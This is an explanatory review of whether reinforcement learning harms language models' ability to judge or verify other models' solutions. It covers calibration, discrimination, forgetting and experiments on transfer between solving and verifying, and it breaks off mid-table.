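# Does reinforcement learning make models worse at judging other models' outputs?

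## What does it mean for one model to judge another, and where does RL enter?

Developers routinely use one language model, called a judge, to assess another model's output. The judge may decide whether an answer is right, give it a score, or choose between two answers. Developers use judges to grade benchmark answers and to pick the best of several candidate answers. They also use judges to supply rewards for training other models, so a judge's errors can affect how those models behave.

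Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce highly rewarded ones. Most chat and reasoning models go through some RL after their initial training on text. The same models then serve as judges, often without any training in judging. It is hard to determine whether RL makes them better or worse judges, because RL can affect a judge in several ways and a measure such as accuracy can rise while the judge catches fewer errors.

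### Kinds of judge

The simplest kind is the prompted judge, an existing model that is given a question, an answer, and instructions to assess the answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In the formats they described, the judge compares two answers or grades a single one, with or without a reference solution. They wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots, and on that task GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

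GPT-4 was less reliable at judging maths answers. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Prompting it for step-by-step reasoning cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3. GPT-4 misjudged answers even to elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, which is early evidence that solving a problem and checking someone else's solution are different skills.

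A verifier is a judge that assesses whether a solution is correct. Any prompted model can act as one, but developers can also train a model to do it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a fuller version, the model first writes a check of each step, and the score is averaged over 32 such checks. A verifier that gives its assessment as text is called a generative verifier. Zhang and colleagues used theirs for best-of-N selection, in which a solver (the model being judged) writes N solutions and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share of problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got right from 73% to 93.4%.

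A reward model outputs a number and no text. Developers train it on labelled examples, either correct and incorrect solutions or answers that people preferred and rejected. To compare two answers, it scores each separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, uses reward models this way. Developers use them mainly in training, because RL needs a reward for each of a very large number of outputs.

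In a hand-picked example from *Generative Verifiers*, a written check caught an error that a reward model missed. In the word problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a discount for buying both. The solution overlooked the word "each" and charged for only one. The reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote out what the step should have been, found the mismatch, and scored the solution 0.0015.

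These kinds are not strictly separate in practice. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses generative verifiers to supply rewards in RL, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines reward models' scores with prompted judges' yes-or-no verdicts.

### The training methods

Each of these models starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and a copy of the model saved at any stage is called a checkpoint.

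Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer y to a question x. It raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer by minimising −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_t is the next token and y_<t are the tokens before it. SFT never scores answers the model writes itself. It can teach a model to judge answers as easily as to solve problems. For example, Zhang and colleagues used SFT to train verifiers, with "Yes" or "No" as the target.

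Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the given answer with a learned reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a first round of SFT and then ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the SFT model to score higher on it, using an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty for moving away from the SFT model limited how much the new model could exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward in RLHF therefore tracks what people approve of when they read an answer, and the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

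Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Tülu 3*, along with a family of open models. A program extracts the final answer to a maths problem and compares it with the known one, or tests whether a response meets a stated constraint, such as a number of paragraphs. The model gets a fixed reward if its response passes and nothing otherwise. Their training set had roughly 30,000 prompts of these two kinds.

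In *Tülu 3*, RLVR came after SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues released a checkpoint after every stage, so readers can see what each one added. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR, so the RL stage added 3.3 points. Comparing the base model with the finished one would have credited RL with the gains from all three stages, and many experiments on judging make that comparison.

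RLVR specifies where the reward comes from. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) specifies what to do with it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, which needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an output ought to score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

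A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 16 of the 64 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 64 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) discusses.

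The labels RLVR and GRPO are independent. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO, while *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model. So you can't tell what a model's developers rewarded just from knowing that they trained it with GRPO.

### Four routes from RL to a judge

What they rewarded matters a great deal, because the question of whether RL harms judgement runs together four different situations.

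A developer may train a model with RL to solve problems and then ask it to judge. Because the training rewarded correct answers and not correct verdicts, any change in the model's judging is a side effect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models are examples. Each exists both as a base model and after post-training with GRPO, so researchers can compare the two versions as judges.

A chat model trained on human preferences can also act as a judge. Its judging is again a by-product of training, but the training rewarded approval rather than correctness. Zheng and colleagues chose models such as GPT-4 as judges partly because RLHF had already brought them close to human preferences. That is a good reason to use them to predict which of two answers people will like, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether a proof is valid.

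When developers build a reward model from an RL-trained checkpoint, RL enters only through that starting point, because they then fit the model with ordinary supervised training on labelled examples. They can also choose a starting point without RL. OpenAI started the InstructGPT reward model from an SFT checkpoint, and *DeepSeekMath* started its own from a base model. Experiments need to test whether an RL-trained starting point makes the reward model a worse judge.

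Finally, developers can use RL to train a model to judge by rewarding correct verdicts. *RM-R1* (2025) does this with GRPO for a reward model that reasons in text before it decides. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists other examples, including RL-Tango, which trains a solver and a verifier side by side, and FlexiVe, whose reward favours correct verdicts and penalises needless length. Such training should improve the aspects of judging that the reward measures, but the aspects it leaves out are a concern.

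We need an argument to apply evidence from one of these situations to another. For example, if training on maths problems made a model a careless verifier, that would be no reason to expect carelessness from a model rewarded for careful verification.

### Measuring verdicts

A verifier accepts or rejects each solution, and each solution is in fact correct or wrong. The standard measures come from counting the four combinations:

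- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.
- Verifier gain is precision minus the solver's own accuracy.

Verifier gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced, answers a practical question. Suppose a user keeps drawing solutions from the solver until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the verifier's precision, and the gain is the improvement over taking the solver's first attempt. If s is the solver's accuracy, then

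precision = (s × TPR) / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

so precision depends on the solver as well as on the verifier. Accuracy does too. TPR and FPR do not, at least arithmetically, because each looks only at the correct solutions or only at the wrong ones.

This dependence can mislead anyone choosing a judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing in which 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while a second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct verdicts on the two classes. On that measure the first judge scores higher, 81% to 75%.

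### A worked example

The same problem is more severe when RL changes both the solver and the judge. For example, suppose a hypothetical model solves 100 problems and then judges its own solutions, once before RL and once after. The last column shows what would have happened if RL had improved the solving but left the judge's two rates unchanged.

| | Before RL | After RL | After RL, with the old TPR and FPR |
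|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 | 86 | 81 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 82% | 90% | 88% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Precision | 81.8% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Verifier gain, in points | 21.8 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The judge's accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, but it now accepts six of the ten wrong solutions, up from three. A judge that accepted every solution without reading it would also score 90%, because 90 of the 100 solutions are correct.

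Gain fell from about 22 points to 3.5, mostly because the solver became more accurate rather than because the judge got worse. If the judge's rates had stayed the same, gain would still have dropped to about 6 points. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so gain cannot exceed one minus the solver's accuracy, which was 40 points before RL and only 10 afterwards.

The false positive rate does not have this ceiling, but it can be misleading for another reason. The ten solutions that are still wrong after RL are probably not typical of the original forty, because RL tends to remove the crude mistakes and those that remain may be ones that any judge would miss. The cleanest test is therefore to have both checkpoints judge the same solutions. If the new rates held on the original 100 solutions, the RL-trained judge would accept about 57 of the 60 correct ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, and its accuracy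 would be 73%, compared with 82% before RL.

The change would also affect benchmarks. Collot and colleagues show that using a judge multiplies any true difference between two solvers by TPR minus FPR. In the example, that factor falls from 0.60 to 0.36, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points under the old judge and about 3.6 under the new one.

### Measuring confidence

Many judges give a probability that a solution is correct, either alongside a verdict or instead of one. These probabilities can be good in two separate ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the solutions are correct, so that about 70% of the solutions given a 70% probability are correct. They discriminate if correct solutions get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

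Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual procedure, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. An ECE of zero is perfect. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

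A judge can be perfect on one of these properties and poor on the other. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 solutions are correct. A judge that gives all 100 a 60% probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC of 0.5 means it can't tell good solutions from bad. Another judge gives 99% to every correct solution and 85% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is about 0.35, and its Brier score of 0.29 is worse than the first judge's 0.24.

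Which failure matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N selection needs only the ranking, so the second judge would make no errors. With a cut-off at 50%, the same judge would accept every wrong solution, a false positive rate of 100%, but raising the cut-off to 90% would remove every error. No cut-off would let the first judge separate right solutions from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same score. So if RL only inflates a judge's confidence, a developer with some labelled examples can largely correct it by rescaling the scores. Rescaling can't restore lost discrimination, because the information is missing from the scores.

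The same measures apply to a solver's confidence in its own answers, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC this way. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) studies the confidence of a model that grades students' answers, where being right means giving the correct grade. A model could be overconfident about its own answers and still well calibrated when grading others' answers, so evidence about its confidence as a solver does not establish how well calibrated it is as a grader.

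## Why might training on outcomes distort judgement?

RL directly changes a judge's verdicts only when the reward depends on those verdicts. A reward for correct solutions does not depend on them, so it can affect judging only indirectly. The direct effect is easier to analyse because a short calculation gives the probability that each kind of training favours.

### One uncertain solution under four objectives

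Suppose a judge can't be sure whether a solution is correct. Of all the solutions that look the same to this judge, a fraction p = 0.7 are correct. The judge answers "correct" with probability q and "wrong" with probability 1 − q.

When a judge trained on correctness labels by supervised learning assigns probability q to solutions that are correct 70% of the time, its average cross-entropy loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. At q = 0.99 the loss is more than twice as high (1.39 against 0.61), because the 30% of solutions that are wrong then incur a large loss. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that, in general, minimising cross-entropy also minimises the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. The judge's calibration therefore depends on how representative those data are. If real solutions contain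 more errors than the training set did, 70% will be too high.

Suppose each output has a 70% chance of being correct, and the judge answers "correct" with probability q. If a right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the judge's average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the best policy is to answer "correct" every time. A judge that answers "correct" 70% of the time is right in 58% of cases, while one that always does so is right in 70%. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among fixed options, says this kind of reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

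In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also measured growing overconfidence during RLVR, and they prove a related result for solvers. With a 0/1 reward and no bonus for randomness, a model can maximise its expected reward by putting all its probability on a single correct output. Any mixture of correct outputs gets the same reward, so their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong. But when a judge is uncertain between two verdicts, it maximises expected reward only by always giving the one more likely to be right.

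Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the reference judge is calibrated, it answers "correct" with probability p, and training maximises

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q) − β[q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

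Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log-odds(q) = log-odds(p) + (2p − 1)/β

where the log-odds of x is log(x/(1 − x)). With p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 4.85, which takes q from 0.7 to about 0.99. The penalty does so little because certainty is cheap: going all the way to q = 1 adds 0.12 to the average reward and costs only 0.036 in penalty. The optimal q for some other cases is:

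| Calibrated probability p | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.988 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 | 0.99999999 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the general form of this optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every option keeps some probability. That is true, but the table shows that this probability can be very small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and uses this to explain why RL makes outputs less diverse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximising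 average reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Without a penalty, longer training should therefore sharpen the probabilities further.

The fourth objective scores the judge's stated confidence, c, that the solution is correct. Under a Brier reward, the judge loses (1 − c)² if the solution is correct and c² if it is wrong. If the solution has a 70% chance of being correct, the average loss is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Stating 0.99 raises it to 0.29. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the judge's true confidence gives the best expected score. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that honesty remains optimal when a Brier reward is added to the usual 0/1 reward.

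### The reward matters more than the algorithm

RL can also train the verdict probability itself to be calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a reward that does this. The judge samples a verdict and receives 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that verdict. Suppose an output has a 70% chance of being correct, and the judge gives "correct" a probability of q. At q = 0.7, the average reward is 0 for both "correct" (0.7 − 0.7) and "wrong" (0.3 − 0.3), so q stays where it is. At q = 0.9, the average reward is −0.2 for "correct" and +0.2 for "wrong", so training lowers q. The average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score.

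*SanSi* compares RL using this kind of reward with supervised training. In three pairs of runs, both methods reached about 72% accuracy, but RL had the lower ECE each time, averaging 0.076 against 0.093. So overconfidence isn't inherent in RL, and the calculation implies that the 0/1 reward causes it.

GRPO can make a model overconfident even with a proper reward, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a group of stated confidences clusters around 0.7. If the solution is correct, the Brier reward rises with confidence at a rate of 0.6. If it is wrong, the reward falls at a rate of 1.4. Over many such solutions, 70% of them correct, the two effects cancel, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two rates equal in size, so the correct 70% outweigh the wrong 30% and the stated confidence rises.

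*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives the same bias for a log-likelihood reward and reports that predictions are calibrated when GRPO runs without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the distortion can cause overconfidence, but can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options. Predicting a judge's calibration therefore requires knowing both the reward and how the algorithm normalises it.

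### Calibration without discrimination

In the formula for q, both terms grow with p, so a solution with a higher p always gets a higher q, and the ranking of solutions and AUROC stay the same. Verdicts at a 50% cut-off don't change either, because q exceeds one half exactly when p does. A judge that samples its verdicts even becomes more accurate. But the probabilities become less informative. With β = 0.1, a judge that samples its verdicts would accept a wrong solution that looked 70% likely to be correct 70% of the time before training and 99% of the time afterwards, and its score would no longer indicate much doubt.

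Rescaling can undo much of this. For β = 0.1, dividing the log-odds by 5.5 turns 0.92, 0.992 and 0.99996 back into 0.61, 0.71 and 0.86, close to the original 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. But rescaling can't separate scores that have been rounded to the same value. A system that stores probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format used in training, rounds everything above about 0.998 to 1. At β = 0.05, a 70% solution and a 90% solution would then have the same score. Storing the log-odds instead of the probabilities delays the problem.

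The calculation assumes that the judge starts out calibrated, but a real judge may underrate some good solutions and overrate some bad ones. Rewarding correct verdicts can correct these errors, making the judge better at telling good solutions from bad even as it inflates the judge's confidence. The reference model's biases can also persist. If p is exactly 0.5, the reward favours neither verdict, so a reference judge that usually accepts such solutions will go on accepting them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a similar bias for human preferences, in which the trained model overstates the preference for whichever option the reference model already favoured.

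Xie and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data, which included yes-or-no questions about whether its own answers were correct. Average AUROC was 0.806 before training and 0.809 after GRPO, which fits the prediction that the model would still be able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But SFT raised it to 0.879, so GRPO missed an improvement that was possible with the same data.

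SFT also cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while another round of GRPO cut it only to 0.135. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO degrades confidence, but their starting model had already been trained with GRPO, and the extra round didn't worsen its ECE. The experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that GRPO damaged it.

Saturated scores can also make it hard to control how often a model looks things up. In one test, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few scores were between those values. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

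### Spillover from solving

None of this applies to a model that RL has trained only to solve problems, since its reward never depends on a verdict. Its judging can still change, because the same weights produce both solutions and verdicts, but the direction of this spillover is hard to predict from the training objective.

Training a model to solve problems could also make it a better judge. A judge that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with the one it is judging, and the training may strengthen habits of checking that carry over. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that RL works by redistributing probability among things a model already does. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so, while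 one with a 0.5% chance failed. By the same logic, if a solver sometimes checks its working and those attempts succeed more often, RL should make checking more common. It is unclear whether the solver would check another model's working as carefully.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of helpful spillover in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. When the cards were described in text, RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. On a navigation task with changed directions, RL raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. RL also made the model better at recognising the cards in images, which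 the game requires. These tests are much closer to the training task than judging is to solving, so they make helpful spillover plausible but don't show how far it extends.

Spillover could also harm judgement in at least two ways. First, the updates that improve solving may cause forgetting by disturbing whatever the model uses to judge. Second, RL may make the model overconfident. This matters if the model judges by working out its own answer and accepting any solution that matches it. If RL has made it almost certain of its answers, it will be almost certain even when it is wrong, and it will accept solutions that share its mistake.

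### Does RL cause much forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a reason to expect little distortion of judgement. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on one new task at a time (maths, chemistry questions or tool use), using either SFT or RL on the same prompts. The RL runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and older skills. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older skills stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after maths training.

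Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training examples come from. RL is on-policy, meaning it trains on outputs the model has just produced, so each update shifts probability among answers that were already fairly likely. SFT can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have written. To test this, they tried an RL method that learns only from correct samples, and it behaved like GRPO, while a method that learns from both good and bad examples written by other models behaved like SFT.

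Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The model's internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed closer to the original after RL (similarity of 0.94) than after SFT (0.56), where 1 means no change. In the image classifier, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL protects against forgetting by keeping the model close to the original.

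The six benchmarks covered sentence completion (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), pronoun resolution (Winogrande) and programming (HumanEval), but none tested judging. High scores on them are also weak evidence of good calibration, because a model can become far too confident on a multiple-choice test and still get the same score, as long as its preferred option stays the same.

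*RL's Razor* also proves that, under idealised conditions, RL converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. When a solution has a 70% chance of being correct, no policy available to the judge always succeeds, so the theorem doesn't show that RL would preserve the judge's calibrated probability.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings, which again suggests that on-policy data explains why RL causes less forgetting. But KL divergence predicted forgetting less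 well than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52. In a simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model already did. The other tasks included maths and safety, but not checking solutions.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that RLVR often comes with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills a model previously had. Both findings can be true, since RL can cause less forgetting than SFT and still cause a good deal over a long enough run. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for a single pass through narrow datasets, and leave open what happens in the largest models.

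### What each explanation predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations for a judge tested before and after RL on the same set of solutions:

| What RL does | Calibration | Discrimination | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpens verdicts through a 0/1 reward | Worse | About the same | Rescaling repairs most of the damage, and a proper reward avoids it |
| Improves reasoning that judging also uses | Could go either way | Better | The gains are largest on problems that the model has newly learned to solve |
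| Causes the model to forget how to judge | Could go either way | Worse | Rescaling doesn't help, and SFT does more damage for the same gain in solving |
| Makes the judge too sure of its own answers | Worse | Worse where its answers are wrong | The judge accepts wrong solutions that match its own answer |

More than one of these effects can occur at once. Training could improve a model's reasoning on problems it can solve while making it a worse judge on problems it can't, leaving its average accuracy unchanged. Measuring the false positive rate separately for each group of problems would reveal the difference.

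## Does learning to solve problems by RL help or harm the checking of solutions?

RL on problem-solving has so far shown no consistent effect on how accurately a model judges another model's solutions. In the closest thing to a clean test, RL left one small model's accuracy about the same, raised another's and lowered a third's. Accuracy changes more when models judge their own solutions, but RL also changes those solutions, so the cause is harder to identify.

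### Judging another model's solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test with three models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two copies each of Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B, 3B and 7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. One copy learned to solve problems and was rewarded when its final answer matched the reference. The other learned to verify solutions and was rewarded when its verdict was right. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size and group size.

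Chen and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions it had written itself. At each step, the model attempted a batch of problems several times each, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong attempts, along with every problem the model had failed on all its attempts. From the rest, they drew equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, covering many different problems. The model then judged these solutions, and GRPO reinforced the right verdicts. Because of the equal split, a judge that accepted everything would be rewarded only half the time, however good the model had become at solving problems.

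All the models then judged solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Their accuracy, averaged over eight verdicts per solution, was:

| Size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't bring a matching improvement in verification. The average change in verification across the three model sizes, 0.04 points, fits that conclusion. But training on solving seems to have carried over quite well to judging in the 7B model, which gained 4.4 points from it, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to verify.

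Any single row is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues don't report how many solutions the models judged. The difference between two judges with accuracies near 60% would have a standard error of about 3 points with 500 solutions and about 1.8 points with 1,500. The true standard errors are probably smaller, since the judges saw the same solutions and gave eight verdicts on each. So the 3B model's fall of 4.6 points may well be real for that checkpoint.

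The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so it's unclear whether a second run would produce the same fall. If we treat the three model sizes as three draws of a single effect, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −11 to +11 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. It also gives no good reason to think that RL makes 3B models worse at checking and 7B models better.

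Because the results are accuracies, they don't show whether the 3B model began accepting more wrong solutions or rejecting more correct ones. Chen and colleagues also don't report what share of the solutions were correct. If 70% were correct, a judge that accepted everything would beat every model in the table. Whatever the share, either always accepting or always rejecting would score at least 50%, more than the 1.5B model scored before or after learning to solve problems, so that model had very little judging ability to lose. Some of its 16.7-point gain from verification training may come from learning to give a usable verdict.

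Training to solve may have improved the 1.5B model too little to show the side effects of better solving. In a separate test on four maths benchmarks, with answers chosen by majority vote over 32 attempts, it raised the model's average only from 23.1% to 23.4%. Voting can, however, hide gains in the accuracy of single attempts. Qwen2.5-Instruct had also already been through GRPO, so the "before training" column includes any damage from that round.

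A further test suggests that learning to solve problems does little to improve checking. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5B model vote on answers, and let its verdicts on its own attempts influence the vote. This lowered the average score by about 0.9 points for the starting model and 0.8 for the one trained to solve, so training to solve had not made the verdicts useful. For the model trained to verify, the average rose by 1.5 points, though more than half of that gain came from one extra problem solved on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition test.

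In the other test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue those solutions. To succeed, they had to notice that the work so far was wrong. The model trained to verify recovered much more often than the starting model, while the one trained to solve recovered only marginally more often. This test usefully complements the verdict test by measuring whether error detection affects what the model does, without asking for a verdict.

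### Learning to verify also taught solving

Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Models that had never received a reward for solving a problem solved about as many as models trained for nothing else. Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the two kinds of training, with these average solving accuracies on six maths benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
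| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verifying only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verifying first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The row for training on both solving and judging in every step uses the method from *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, which rewards answers and verdicts within a single RL process. In the alternating schedule, the model trains on solving for a fixed number of steps, then on judging the answers it has just produced, and then returns to solving. The alternating schedule beat solving-only training by 0.9 to 2.5 points at every model size. The scores measure only solving, so they don't show how well the alternating models would judge answers they didn't produce.

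The verifying-only models also wrote much less, averaging 1,152 tokens per problem at 7B, compared with 4,458 for the solving-only model. Chen and colleagues think the verifying-only models check their work only when they detect that something has gone wrong, which avoids a lot of needless rechecking.

This asymmetry might be expected because a model judging a maths solution will often work through the problem, so a reward for right verdicts can also reinforce good mathematical reasoning. A reward for right answers doesn't reinforce judging in the same way. But the table compares trained models only with each other, so for the 3B and 7B models it doesn't show how much either kind of training improved on the starting model.

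*JudgeRLVR* (2026) provides a second example, with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training it first to judge and then to solve gave higher maths accuracy than training it only to solve, with outputs about 42% shorter. The paper also measured how likely the outputs were under the model from before RL. Training only to solve hardly changed this likelihood, while training to judge noticeably lowered it. So judge training changed the style of the model's reasoning, and some of the benefit may come from the new style rather than from a better ability to recognise correct solutions.

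The pattern also holds in programming. *$V_1$* (2026) trained one model both to write code and to compare pairs of its own solutions. The model's first attempts were better than those of a baseline trained with RL only to write code. These results suggest that solving and judging share some skill. If so, the weak transfer from solving to judging can't be explained by the two skills being unrelated.

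### Judging one's own solutions

The largest loss of judgement appears in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of RL on several kinds of task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then started six RL runs with GRPO from the resulting SFT checkpoint. Five runs each covered one domain: maths, coding, science, instruction following, or agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over several turns. The sixth mixed all five. The researchers also distilled the five single-domain models into one by training the SFT checkpoint to imitate them on outputs it generated itself.

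Each model then judged its own work on AIME 2024 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench v5 (coding), GPQA-Diamond (science) and IFEval (instruction following). In one version of the test, the judge saw only the final answer. In the other, it saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to say whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct one. The averages over the four benchmarks were:

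| Model | Problems solved | Judging from the final answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.5 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| RL on maths | 69.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| RL on coding | 63.0 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
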